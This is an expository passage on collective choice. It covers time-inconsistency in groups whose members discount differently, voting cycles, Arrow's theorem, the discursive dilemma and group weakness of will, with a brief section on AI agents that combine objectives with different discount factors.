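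A commenter on the post disputes the convergence itself. He argues that people who agree on an abstract goal have not necessarily agreed on any action. If we describe the world as having only two states, "good" and "bad", nearly everyone will recommend moving from bad to good. But if they disagree about which real situations are good, they will still disagree about every real action.

The post's defender answers with a small model that has six possible states of the world, a to f. One person ranks the top three a, b, c and the other ranks them c, b, a, and both put d, e and f far below. If the first three states are grouped as x and the last three as y, both people prefer x. Both would be content with a state drawn at random from x, and b is an obvious compromise. The defender adds that the grouping isn't a matter of taste, because good abstractions reflect how the world is organised, just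 as anyone who studied enough of the particles in two orbiting bodies would discover the two bodies.

The commenter is not persuaded. He supposes that the two agents are himself and a flatworm, where a is his ideal world, b is the current world and c is the flatworm's ideal world. He says he would keep trying to improve the current world even if the flatworm was satisfied with it, and that he would not be happy enough in the flatworm's ideal world.

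Suppose the first person assigns utilities of 10, 9 and 8 to a, b and c, the second assigns 8, 9 and 10, and both assign 0 to d, e and f. With equal weights, a, b and c each total 18, so the sum ranks them equally and well above the other three. Giving the first person slightly more weight makes a's total the highest, while giving the second slightly more makes c's the highest. A forecaster could use the shared preference for x to predict that the pair will try to avoid d, e and f, but any more specific prediction requires knowing who has more power. The same is true for anyone trying to predict what Alice and Bob will do with the cake.

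## Combining members who discount the future differently

A planner who adds up utilities faces a new problem when the options pay off at different dates. Patient members give next year more weight than impatient members do, and a group that combines those weights may make a plan and later abandon it, even if no member is weak-willed and each would have kept to their own plan. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man has, on average, about 50% more years left to live than he does. She has good reason to give savings more weight than he would, but most couples have to agree on one savings plan.

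### A consistent couple that reverses its plans

Jackson and Yariv imagine a couple, Constantine and Patience, who consume everything jointly and enjoy it equally. Each discounts at a constant rate, with a discount factor of 0.5 per day for Constantine and 0.8 for Patience. They make decisions by adding their utilities with equal weights.

Suppose the couple can have 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow. Today's option is worth 10 + 10 = 20 to the couple, and tomorrow's is worth 15 × 0.8 + 15 × 0.5 = 19.5, so they take the 10. If both options come a day later, the 10 is worth 10 × (0.8 + 0.5) = 13 and the 15 is worth 15 × (0.64 + 0.25) = 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. But when tomorrow comes, the comparison is again 20 against 19.5, and they take the 10.

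Neither of them would do this alone. Constantine always takes the 10, because he values 15 a day later at 7.5, and Patience always waits, because she values it at 12. But together they behave like the present-biased person in the beta-delta example, and a trader can exploit them in the same way. If they hold a claim to 10 on day 1, they will swap it today for 15 on day 2. On day 1 they will pay a fee of 0.2 to swap back, because 9.8 at once has a combined value of 19.6 to them, while waiting has a combined value of 19.5. They end up with 9.8 instead of 10, which is worse for both, so the couple fails the test of sure loss unless it looks ahead.

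The couple reverses its choice because its discount factor is not constant. It waits for the 15 whenever its discount factor for the extra day is above 10/15, or about 0.67.

| Days from now | Patience's weight | Constantine's weight | Sum | Couple's discount factor for the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.685 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.716 |
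| 5 | 0.328 | 0.031 | 0.359 | 0.774 |
| 10 | 0.107 | 0.001 | 0.108 | 0.797 |

Constantine's weights shrink faster than Patience's, so hers make up a growing share of the sum. The couple's discount factor starts at 0.65, the average of their individual factors, and rises towards Patience's 0.8 without reaching it. The couple is therefore more patient when choosing for next week than when choosing for today.

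The sum of two members' utilities is present-biased unless their discount factors are equal. With constant discounting, the weights fall by the same proportion each day, so the weight for today multiplied by the weight for day 2 must equal the square of the weight for day 1. If the members' discount factors are a and b, this requires 2(a² + b²) = (a + b)², or (a − b)² = 0. For Constantine and Patience, the left side of the first equation is 1.78 and the right side is 1.69. Jackson and Yariv proved more generally that if members share a utility function for each period's consumption, any weighted sum of their utilities is present-biased whenever at least two members with different discount factors have positive weight.

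If the discount factors in a large population are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group's weight on a benefit t periods away is 1/(1 + t). This is hyperbolic discounting, which the beta-delta model approximates. A population can match the beta-delta model exactly if some members care only about today. Suppose 40% do, and the other 60% have a discount factor of 0.95 per day. Everyone counts today's benefits but only the 60% count later ones, so the average value of a stream of benefits is u₀ + 0.6(0.95u₁ + 0.95²u₂ + …). This is the same formula as in the earlier example of a person with a beta of 0.6 and a delta of 0.95. An economist who fitted a representative agent to this population's behaviour would find severe present bias, even though no member is present-biased.

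### Why other ways of combining them fail

Adding up utilities might be the wrong method. The couple could instead agree to discount at a constant 0.65, the average of their two factors. This would stop the reversals, but the couple would turn down some offers that both members want. Suppose their utility is proportional to what they consume, and someone offers to change their consumption over the next three days.

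| | Today: +97 | Tomorrow: −308 | Day after: +237 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constantine, at 0.5 | 97 | −154 | 59 | about +2 |
| Patience, at 0.8 | 97 | −246 | 152 | about +2 |
| The couple, at 0.65 | 97 | −200 | 100 | about −3 |

Constantine likes the offer because the gain comes first and he barely counts the rest. Patience likes it because the gain on the last day makes up for most of tomorrow's loss. A discounter halfway between them rejects it, because he gives more weight to tomorrow's loss than Constantine does and less to the last day's gain than Patience does.

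Jackson and Yariv used offers of this shape to prove a general theorem. They assumed that:

- Each member adds up the utility of a common stream of consumption, discounted by their own constant factor.
- The members' utility functions and the group's are smooth, and members' utility rises with consumption.
- The group satisfies unanimity, which is their version of the Pareto condition.
- The group is time-consistent, in the sense that its ranking of two streams stays the same when both move back by a period, and does not depend on periods in which the streams are identical.

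An older theorem by the economist Tjalling Koopmans implies that a group meeting the last condition must discount at a single constant rate. If that rate matches no member's, the group violates unanimity on a three-period offer like the one above. The group must therefore use some member's discount factor, and a similar argument over five periods shows that it must also use that member's utility function. That member is then a dictator, although a different group may have a different one. If several members share the discount factor but have different utility functions, the group can combine their utilities instead. *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), the published version of this result, summarises it as the claim that every efficient and non-dictatorial way of combining the members' utilities is time-inconsistent.

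The theorem fails in some simple cases. If all the members have the same discount factor, the group can average their utilities and remain consistent. If there are only two periods and the members differ only in patience, the group can average their discount factors, because there is no middle period that an offer could take from to give to both ends.

Stéphane Zuber found a similar result for people who each have their own stream of consumption. As Jackson and Yariv describe it, a planner can combine such people in a stationary and consistent way only if they all have the same discount factor. They also compare the problem to combining people who disagree about probabilities, with periods in place of states of the world and discount factors in place of beliefs. Dietrich's remedy can be applied here too. If the couple multiplies the two members' weights for each day and takes the square root,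 its weight for day t is 0.632 to the power t, which is constant discounting. This makes the couple's plans stable, but 0.632 is neither member's factor, so by the theorem the couple will sometimes reject what both members prefer, as in the duel.

### Voting on plans

A group could also vote between plans without a collective utility function. Jackson and Yariv show that even if the members differ only in patience, the one with the middle discount factor does not decide every vote, and the group's preferences can be inconsistent. In their example, one voter cares only about the first period, another has a discount factor of 0.5 and a third does not discount. Here are three plans of the kind they use, with utility again proportional to consumption.

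| Plan | Consumption in periods 1, 2 and 3 | First voter (0) | Second voter (0.5) | Third voter (1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| B | 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| C | 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

The first and third voters prefer B to A, the first and second prefer C to B, and the second and third prefer A to C. The group's preferences by majority vote therefore form a cycle, like the coffee drinker's, although each voter's preferences are transitive. The second voter loses the vote between A and B because the most impatient and the most patient voters both prefer B.

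Voting cycles exist in any group of three or more voters who share a utility function, unless a majority has the same discount factor. But they depend on having a varied enough set of plans to choose from. If, for any two available plans, one only moves consumption earlier than the other, voting produces no cycles. A council that votes only on how much to save this year may therefore be coherent, while one that can shift money freely among several years' budgets may not.

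### An experiment with sixty planners

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested whether people who choose on behalf of others show the same bias. The subjects' own impatience could have confounded the results. People who receive delayed cash can also borrow or save, so their choices may reflect their bank balance more than their patience. Jackson and Yariv therefore assigned discount factors to the members of imaginary groups and told the subjects what each option was worth to each member after discounting.

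Sixty subjects at the University of California, Los Angeles each made 38 choices for groups of three. Nobody's choices affected their own pay. After each round, the experimenters paired the subjects at random, gave each a place in their partner's group, and paid them what their partner had chosen for that place.

In one pair of choices, the first member had a discount factor of 0.2 and the second had 0.9. In the first choice, the subject decided whether these two would receive 105 at once or 160 a period later. The second choice delayed both payments by one period. The third member received 80 whatever the subject chose.

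| Option | First member | Second member | Third member | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 now | 105 | 105 | 80 | 290 |
| 160 after one period | 32 | 144 | 80 | 256 |
| 105 after one period | 21 | 95 | 80 | 196 |
| 160 after two periods | 6 | 130 | 80 | 216 |

More than a third of the subjects chose the earlier payment in the first choice and the later payment in the second, as someone maximising the sum would. Across all such choices, 75% of the subjects were present-biased and only one of the sixty was consistent. The others were biased towards the future or had no clear pattern. Just under a third of the subjects chose as if they cared only about the sum, and the rest also seemed to give some weight to equality.

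The experiment shows that ordinary views about how to divide benefits make a group present-biased. It provides less evidence about whether planners go back on their plans. The subjects saw lists of payoffs and never had to wait, so someone who chose 105 now and later chose 160 after two periods had not gone back on a plan. They also decided alone, so the results do not show whether a committee that discusses its choices is more or less consistent than its members.

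### Evaluating from a fixed date

The main reply to the theorem is that it asks for more than keeping to a plan. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, distinguish three properties:

- Stationarity concerns a single date. If the group prefers one stream to another, it still prefers it when both start a period later.
- Time invariance means that the group uses the same ranking every day, counting from that day. If it prefers 10 now to 15 a day later on Monday, it has the same preference on Tuesday.
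- Time consistency, as before, means keeping to the plan chosen earlier.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. A person who discounts at a constant rate has all three, so economists who study individuals have little reason to separate them. The present-biased person favours the present in the same way each day, so they have time invariance but not the other two. The same is true of the couple when it gives its members equal weights every morning.

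Millner and Heal accept that a non-dictatorial group whose members discount differently cannot be stationary. In their view, what Jackson and Yariv call time consistency is actually stationarity and time invariance together. A group that gives up time invariance can still keep to its plans by evaluating every option from one fixed date, such as a couple's wedding day.

Suppose Constantine and Patience keep evaluating from day 0. On day 1 they still value the 10 at 13 and the 15 at 13.35, so they wait and would refuse the trader's offer to swap back. They also pass the test of fit, since one utility function over dated outcomes now accounts for the choices they make on any day. That function still reflects both members' preferences.

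But the couple no longer treats its members equally. A couple that evaluates from day 0 makes the same choices as one that starts afresh each day with new weights, in which each member's weight has been multiplied by that member's discount factor for every day that has passed. On day t, Patience's weight is 0.8 to the power t and Constantine's is 0.5 to the power t, so the ratio between them is 1.6 to the power t. It is 1.6 to 1 after one day, about 10 to 1 after five and about 110 to 1 after ten. If the two could consume separately, by day 10 the plan would take 100 units of utility from Constantine, as he then feels them, to give Patience 1. (Something similar happens in markets, where patient savers can come to own most of the wealth.)

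Whether this is unfair depends on how we measure a person's welfare. Millner and Heal show that the same choices fit two descriptions. If welfare on day 10 means how Constantine then values the future, the group has almost stopped counting him. If it means his utility over his whole life, discounted from day 0, the group has given him the same weight throughout, and he has had his share early. We cannot tell from his choices which description is right. Suppose he spent freely in the first week under a plan that he and Patience both accepted. Holding him to that plan seems reasonable, though he will object on day 10, when he cares about that day as much as he once cared about day 0.

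The case for a fixed date is weaker when a group's members change. Millner and Heal think time invariance is often a poor requirement when the same people plan together, but more plausible as a description of choices made by successive generations. A parliament elected in 2050 has no obvious reason to give its citizens the weights that a parliament chose in 2020.

Adams, Cherchye and colleagues (2014) tested the consistency of real households' spending using a condition that a household can meet only if its members share a discount factor and their weights never change. Millner and Heal point out that time consistency requires neither, so a couple could fail the test while following its original plan exactly.

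Millner and Heal claimed that a group that adds up utilities is time-consistent if and only if its weights change in the way just described. Ma (2023), a correction later published under the same title, showed by example that the "only if" part needs a further assumption. The correction does not affect the reply to Jackson and Yariv, because changing the weights this way still makes the couple time-consistent.

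The stronger claim still appears in newer work. *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates* (2026), a paper on dividend payments to shareholders with different discount rates, cites both pairs of economists for the view that non-dictatorial groups that respect unanimity are generically time-inconsistent, although Millner and Heal wrote their paper to dispute that view. Another response is to change the Pareto condition. *Dynamic choices, temporal invariance and variational discounting* (2024) credits Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke with a modified condition compatible with members who discount at constant rates.

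### Artificial agents that serve several people

Researchers who design artificial agents face the same problem when an agent must serve several people or pursue several goals. They usually give the agent a Markovian reward function, which depends only on the current situation and action, not on how the agent got there. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proved that such rewards are not enough to combine goals consistently when the goals have different discount factors.

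His example is an agent that values both work and play. A period of play earns 0.5 and a period of work earns 0.3, but the discount factor is 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Adding up the two gives these values:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent's best plan is to play once and then work. It plays today, but tomorrow its situation is the same as today's, so it again decides to play once and then work. It ends up playing forever, the worst of the four plans.

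Pitis's theorem applies Harsanyi's conditions to goals instead of people, so the agent's value for a plan must be a weighted sum of the plan's values under each goal. The theorem also requires the agent to agree today with the choices it will want to make tomorrow. If the weights never change, these conditions force the agent's discount factor to equal that of every goal with nonzero weight, which is impossible when those goals' discount factors differ.

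His solution is to multiply each goal's weight by its discount factor at every step, so that the weights depend on the agent's history. This is the rule that Millner and Heal found for groups of people. After one period of play, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. The agent has to store only one extra number for each goal.

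When each discount factor is fixed, this history is the number of steps that have passed. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can always maximise the sum of several people's discounted rewards with a plan that depends only on the current situation and a step counter. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob jointly own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. For a single payment of $1 million each, they could expand it and earn $6 million each in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3, so Alice would expand at once and Bob never would. The sum of their discounted earnings is $13 million if they expand at once, $13.5 million if they never do, and about $14.1 million if they wait exactly two years, which is the best plan. An agent that had no counter and worked out the best plan afresh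 each year would always decide to wait two more years, so it would never expand.

Bahmani and colleagues also show that the best plan eventually follows the wishes of the most patient person and uses the others' wishes only to break ties. This can take a long time if people are nearly equally patient. In one example, with discount factors of about 0.526 and 0.524, their bound on how long the less patient person's wishes can affect the plan beyond breaking ties is 762 steps.

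Pitis sees this kind of consistency as a problem because it lets the preferences of the first period govern every later one. He proposes a compromise he calls historical discounting. At each step, the agent mixes the weights it has built up with new ones that reflect its current preferences, so old preferences gradually lose influence. He tested it on a version of the procrastination example in which the agent's taste changes over ten steps until it values only occasional play.

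| Share of the old weights kept at each step | What the agent does | Value by the first period's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Plays once, then works forever | 3.200 |
| 98% | Plays once, works for 50 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 90% | Plays once, works for 14 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0% | Plays for 5 steps, then plays every 10 steps | 2.635 |

Keeping 98% of the old weights sacrifices almost nothing by the first period's preferences, because they discount the distant future so heavily. An agent that does this is slightly inconsistent, but its later preferences eventually determine what it does. The same approach might work for a constitution that each generation can amend a little.

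### When the members are present-biased themselves

All these results assume that every member discounts at a constant rate. Jackson and Yariv describe the evidence on individuals as mixed, since many people look consistent in simple laboratory choices, while models of inconsistent people explain much about how people save and exercise. They assumed consistent members because this makes group inconsistency harder to show, and they remark that inconsistent members would make the group even more inconsistent.

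That is usually right, and the beta-delta model shows how it works. Suppose the members share a delta but have different betas. The average of their valuations is then

u₀ + (average beta) × (δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …).

The group behaves exactly like one present-biased person with the average beta. Having more members does not reduce the bias, because they are all biased in the same direction.

When members also differ in delta, the two sources of bias combine. If Constantine and Patience each have a beta of 0.6 and keep their deltas of 0.5 and 0.8, the couple's discount factor for the first day drops from 0.65 to 0.39. For the second day it is still 0.685, and it still rises towards 0.8 after that. The members' present bias affects only the step from today to tomorrow, while their disagreement keeps raising the couple's discount factor for many days afterwards. An observer with enough data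 could in principle distinguish the two effects, except in cases like the population in which 40% care only about today.

Individual biases can also cancel out. Suppose a couple have the same delta, but one has a beta of 0.6 and the other has a beta of 1.4, which is a bias towards the future. Their average beta is 1, so as a couple they discount at a constant rate and keep to their plans, although neither would alone. This requires the two biases to be equal and opposite. Some planners in Jackson and Yariv's experiment leaned towards the future, but far more leaned towards the present.

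Present-biased members also undermine Millner and Heal's solution. When members discount at constant rates, a group that evaluates from a fixed date still maximises a weighted sum of what its members currently want. It may give Constantine very little weight, but it never overrules everybody. Suppose instead that every member is like the present-biased person in the beta-delta example. In advance, they all plan to wait for the 15, but on day 100 they all want the 10. No weighting of what they want on day 100 would make the group wait, so a group that keeps to the plan overrules everybody.

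Such a group can follow the plan its members unanimously chose or respect their unanimous wishes on day 100, but not both. To follow the plan, it needs a rule that binds the members even when they no longer want to be bound. It also needs a reason to favour their earlier wishes over their later ones, and their discount factors do not provide one.

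## Voting, joint judgement and the weak will of groups

Most groups make their binding decisions by voting. A vote requires only each member's ranking of the options, not utilities, weights or a shared forecast. But the group's ranking can be incoherent even when every member's ranking is coherent and nobody is impatient or tempted.

### A council that goes round in circles

The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem in 1785. Suppose a town council of three can build a library, a swimming pool or a car park on its one plot of land.

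| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flo | Library | Pool | Car park |
| Gus | Pool | Car park | Library |
| Hana | Car park | Library | Pool |

Flo and Hana prefer the library to the pool, Flo and Gus prefer the pool to the car park, and Gus and Hana prefer the car park to the library. The majority's preferences form a cycle, as they did for the voters who differed only in patience.

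An architect who knew these rankings could run a money pump on the council. Suppose the council has approved a design for the library, and the architect charges a small fee for each change of plan. He proposes the car park, and Gus and Hana vote for it. He then proposes the pool, which Flo and Gus support, and then the library, which Flo and Hana support. The council has returned to the library and paid three fees. Each member voted for two of the three changes, but all of them would rather have kept the library and the money.

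The architect can exploit the council even if it foresees his later offers, because he can rearrange them as the coffee drinker's trader did. He first asks for a single fee to leave the library design alone for good. If the council refuses, he will propose the pool, and if it refuses the pool, he will propose the car park. The car park would win the last vote, so the pool would win the middle one. Flo and Hana prefer the library less a fee to the pool, so they vote to pay. This is the clearest way to fail the test of sure loss, because every member ends up worse off, although nobody could exploit any of them alone.

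Real councils have rules that stop this, such as a ban on reopening a question within the year. But then the result depends on the order of the votes. If the council votes on two of the options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. Anyone who knows the chair's agenda can predict the decision, and a utility function for the council would not improve the prediction.

Cycles may be uncommon. Three people's rankings of three options can combine in 216 ways, and only 12 of those produce a cycle. If all rankings were equally likely, the chance of a cycle would be about 6% for three voters and about 9% for a very large electorate.

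A vote also counts the same whether the voter cares a great deal or hardly at all, but someone like Clara, who would not spend an hour on a pension form, may not turn up. Suppose each councillor's ranking is shared by 30 residents who can vote at a town meeting. If 15 of those who agree with Gus and 16 of those who agree with Hana stay at home, Flo's 30 outnumber the other 29, so the meeting's ranking is Flo's. The meeting is coherent because of low turnout, and a different turnout next month could give it Gus's ranking instead.

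### Arrow's theorem

A better voting rule might seem to be the answer. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that any rule must give up something important. He considered rules that turn the members' rankings of three or more options into a ranking for the group. In the usual modern version, the conditions are these:

- The rule works for any complete and transitive rankings the members may have.
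- The group's ranking is also complete and transitive.
- The group satisfies the Pareto condition, preferring whatever all its members prefer.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, and differs from the independence axiom for lotteries.
- No member is a dictator, whose preferences the group always adopts.

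No rule for a finite group meets all five conditions. The proof relies on Condorcet's cycle. A set of members is decisive if the group adopts any preference they all share, whatever everyone else wants. The whole membership is decisive by the Pareto condition. Any decisive set of two or more people can be split into two parts. Suppose everyone in the first part has Flo's ranking, everyone in the second has Gus's, and everyone outside the set has Hana's.

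Both parts prefer the pool to the car park, so the group does too. If the group also prefers the library to the car park, it sides with the first part against everybody else. If it does not, then by transitivity it must prefer the pool to the library, and so sides with the second part against everybody else. Independence ensures that the same part would win on that pair whatever anyone thought of the third option, and a further argument extends its power to every pair. Every decisive set of two or more people therefore contains a smaller decisive set, and repeating the argument eventually leaves a single decisive person.

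Some rules violate independence. Suppose each voter gives two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three voters have Flo's ranking and two have Gus's, so the pool beats the library by 7 points to 6. If Gus's two supporters now move the car park to last place, the library wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about the library and the pool. Harsanyi's planner avoids Arrow's theorem by using more information than people's rankings.

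Arrow's theorem is about rules that must work for every possible set of rankings. It does not imply that any particular council is incoherent, because majority voting may work well for the members' actual rankings.

### When majorities are coherent

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black showed that the majority's ranking is transitive if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged along a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction.

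Suppose the councillors are deciding what share of revenue to save, and Flo's favourite is 2%, Gus's 5% and Hana's 8%. Gus and Hana prefer 5% to any lower figure, and Gus and Flo prefer it to any higher one, so 5% beats every alternative. Preferences over the remaining options are still single-peaked, so we can remove 5% and vote again to find the council's second choice. Repeating this gives a complete ranking with no cycles. The library, pool and car park cannot be arranged on a line in this way, because the middle option would have to be nobody's last choice, and each of the three is somebody's.

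This kind of voting also withstands some weakness of will. If Hana lapses and votes for 6%, or Flo lapses and votes for nothing, the council still saves 5%. A council that averaged the three figures would save less after either lapse. But if Gus lapses and votes for 3%, the council saves 3%. If all three want to save less whenever budget day arrives, the middle figure falls too. The council can therefore have a transitive ranking every day and still abandon its plans.

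Many decisions involve options that cannot be ordered along a single line. If three people divide a fixed sum by majority vote, every division loses to some other, because two of them can always agree to take some of the third's share and split it between themselves.

### Voting on reasons

Groups also vote on what is true. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) describes a problem that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified in courts. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for an injury. The law makes him liable if and only if his negligence caused the injury and he owed the victim a duty of care.

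| | Did he cause the harm? | Did he owe a duty of care? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the court's three majority views contradict one another because a different majority supports each premise and only Judge C belongs to both.

Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. A group can follow its members' views on every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can make its views consistent and sometimes overrule its members. In 2002 Pettit and the philosopher Christian List proved a result resembling Arrow's. No procedure always produces complete and consistent judgements on connected questions of this kind if it accepts any consistent views from the members, gives every member equal influence, and decides each question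 by the same rule, using only the members' views on that question.

List and Pettit discuss the remedy of voting on the premises and accepting whatever follows, so the court finds the defendant liable. This procedure can produce a result that nobody wants. In Pettit's example, the three workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises, so all three oppose the purchase. But two of the three accept each premise, so the company buys the device. The workers' unanimity against the purchase is spurious in the same way as the two duellists'.

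The procedure also gives members a reason to lie. A worker who thinks the danger is serious but the device is useless can block the purchase by voting that the danger is slight, because the group then rejects that premise by two votes to one. The procedure requires the group to decide which questions are premises, too. A group could instead keep its majority view on the conclusion and reject one of the premises.

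Pettit argues that groups with a common purpose can rarely avoid the dilemma, because their earlier decisions become premises for later ones. He imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to increase defence spending. In September it votes on whether to increase other spending.

| | Raise taxes? | Spend more on defence? | Spend more elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
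| Member A | No | Yes | No, spend less |
| Member B | No | No, spend less | Yes |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

If the party cannot borrow, no budget matches all three decisions. In Pettit's view, a party that tolerated this inconsistency would become a laughing-stock, so it must usually let the March and June votes settle the September question. It can revoke an earlier decision now and then, but nobody would take it seriously if it always did so.

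A party that follows this advice has consistent judgements, but maximising expected utility requires much more. Pettit notes that such groups have no degrees of belief or desire in the ordinary sense. They record beliefs as yes-or-no judgements and desires as yes-or-no intentions, and only on matters related to their purpose. We cannot tell from the party's resolutions how much defence spending it would give up for a 10% better chance of avoiding a tax rise.

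### How a group can be weak-willed

In another work of the same year, *Akrasia, collective and individual*, Pettit argues that a group can be akratic. On his definition, an agent is akratic when it fails to act as its beliefs, desires, judgements or intentions require, even though conditions are favourable. Compulsion or intimidation, for example, makes conditions unfavourable. The definition is broader than Davidson's because it covers failures to act on an intention or a desire as well as on a judgement of what is best.

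This could happen to the workers. Their votes on the premises commit the company to giving up the pay rise, and Pettit observes that the chair can announce this as the group's intention when no worker intends it. But the company can act only through its members, and each of them has just concluded that the purchase is a mistake. If they keep the money when they are free to give it up, the group has acted against its own judgement. Hernandez Flowerman (2024), in *Weakness of Political Will*, uses the same example to explain List and Pettit's view that group akrasia arises when members are torn between acting for the group and acting for themselves.

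None of these workers need be weak-willed, since each may be doing what they think best. Weak-willed workers might even help the group keep its resolution. Someone who thinks the device is a waste of money, but gives in when the chair asks for it, acts against their own judgement and in line with the group's. So a group's weakness of will is not the sum of its members' weaknesses, and strengthening the members' wills would not necessarily strengthen the group's.

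Pettit compares akrasia to a constitutional disorder, in which an agent fails to achieve the unity it claims when it presents itself as an agent. The example of the political party suggests that control requires a procedure for bringing earlier decisions to bear on new ones, and members who regard those decisions as their own. Knowing that a committee has resolved to do something gives a person no reason to act unless they also think of that committee as "we". Even then, Pettit holds, each individual must still decide whether to put the group's goals before their own. Putting the group's goals first therefore depends on individuals keeping to a resolution, which people like Ben do badly.

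Szanto (2017), in *Collaborative Irrationality, Akrasia, and Groupthink*, raises a difficulty for any account of this kind. If one person has reasons to pay and another has reasons not to, they have an ordinary conflict of interest, which is not irrational. A group is irrational only if the conflict lies within a single point of view. Szanto therefore sets three requirements for individuals and groups alike. The agent must have beliefs and intentions, keep them reasonably consistent, and assess them all against one unified set of reasons for what to believe and do. The workers meet the third requirement only if they accept the premise-based procedure as their way of deciding what they have reason to do together. If they regard it as a trick by the chair, they have no group judgement to act against.

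Szanto leaves open whether a group itself is ever the irrational agent. He also describes a "spiraling" of irrationality in which people who identify with a group distort one another's judgement and feelings. His main example is a therapy group for smokers, where meetings may weaken the resolve they are meant to strengthen.

Townsend (2013) raises a puzzle about how such groups begin in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*. People are supposed to become a group agent by undertaking to reason together, but a collection of people seems able to undertake this only if it is already an agent. Pettit's remarks about procedure suggest a partial answer, which is that a group agent could grow out of habits nobody chose. Members cannot vote on every procedure, because each vote would itself need a procedure, so they must follow some simply because that is how things are done and nobody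 objects.

### Weakness of political will

Hernandez Flowerman thinks List and Pettit's account of group akrasia is too narrow, because it covers only the gap between a group and its members. In her view, a government's will can also break down internally, somewhere between its aims and its policy. She adapts the philosopher Amélie Rorty's work on individuals to distinguish four such breaks, using American climate policy as her example.

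| Where the break occurs | Her name for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Between the government's basic aims and its commitment to them | Failure of commitment | The parties become polarised around incompatible plans, and Congress passes neither |
| Between its commitment and its view of the options | Failure of rationality | Drastic cuts look politically impossible, so policymakers settle for 2°C of warming instead of 1.5°C |
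| Between its judgement and its decision | True akrasia | A minority uses veto points to block what a majority supports |
| Between its decision and its action | Failure to follow through | The country joins the Paris Agreement and then withdraws |

The United States joined the Paris Agreement under President Obama, left under President Trump and rejoined under President Biden. Since Hernandez Flowerman wrote, Trump has ordered a second withdrawal, in January 2025. She argues that the United States is still the same agent when its officials change, just as a person can change a great deal and remain the same person. This is her reply to the objection that an election replaces the agent instead of changing its mind. She accepts that governments sometimes have good reasons to reverse a policy, and counts a reversal as weak-willed only if it stops the government from pursuing its basic aims.

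The diagnosis therefore depends on what those aims are. The preamble to the American constitution mentions justice and domestic tranquillity, but both parties can claim to pursue them. An observer could also say that the government cares little about the climate and acts accordingly. Its conduct alone does not settle the question, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave about individuals.

Her example of true akrasia is open to a different objection. She takes the government's judgement to be whatever a majority supports. But if a group's judgement is whatever its decision procedure produces, and that procedure includes a veto, a blocked bill was never the government's judgement. On that view the government is divided, and its failure to act is not akratic. She says that many of these obstacles are part of the system's design and may sometimes prevent rash action.

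Vetoes can also protect a government from the kind of exploitation the town council suffered. If every change needs the consent of two chambers with coherent preferences, no series of changes can lead back to the starting point at a loss, because both chambers would have to prefer every step. Removing a veto may therefore end a government's inaction but expose it to cycles. Hernandez Flowerman suggests that governments prone to true akrasia might remove veto points such as the Senate filibuster, while those that fail to commit themselves may need different incentives.

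Adapted preferences are a clearer problem for the maximiser model. A government that ranks a 2°C target above a 1.5°C one only because it thinks the stricter target is unattainable has no stable ranking of the two. If it instead pursues the best target it thinks it can reach, its ranking has not changed, and it could still be maximising. An observer cannot tell the two cases apart until the stricter target becomes attainable and it is clear whether the government adopts it.

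### Which groups can have a will

The philosopher Anthony Quinton held that talk of a group's mind is always metaphorical. On his view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means only that all or most workers are determined to resist it. Pettit replies that this cannot be true of the worker-owned company, which intends to buy the device even though none of its workers does. He adds that this is not mysterious, because any group with the same individual attitudes and the same procedure would have the same intention.

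But his reply covers only organised groups. Pettit argues that three looser kinds of group, which he calls mere collections, mere aggregations and ordered aggregations, cannot be akratic. An opinion poll may find that the public wants lower taxes and more spending on defence and everything else. Nobody can fairly accuse the public of inconsistency, as they could a political party, because each citizen may be consistent and the public has no procedure for reconciling its views. List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* similarly distinguishes aggregate attitudes, such as a poll result, from common attitudes, which members share and know they share, and from corporate attitudes, which belong to an organised group as an agent. People get confused when they treat an aggregate attitude as a corporate one.

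Hernandez Flowerman argues that a political agent must keep its identity as its members change and have a decision procedure whose results need not match any member's view. The Supreme Court, the Senate and a party's national committee qualify, but the American people do not, so she uses "the United States" to mean its governing institutions.

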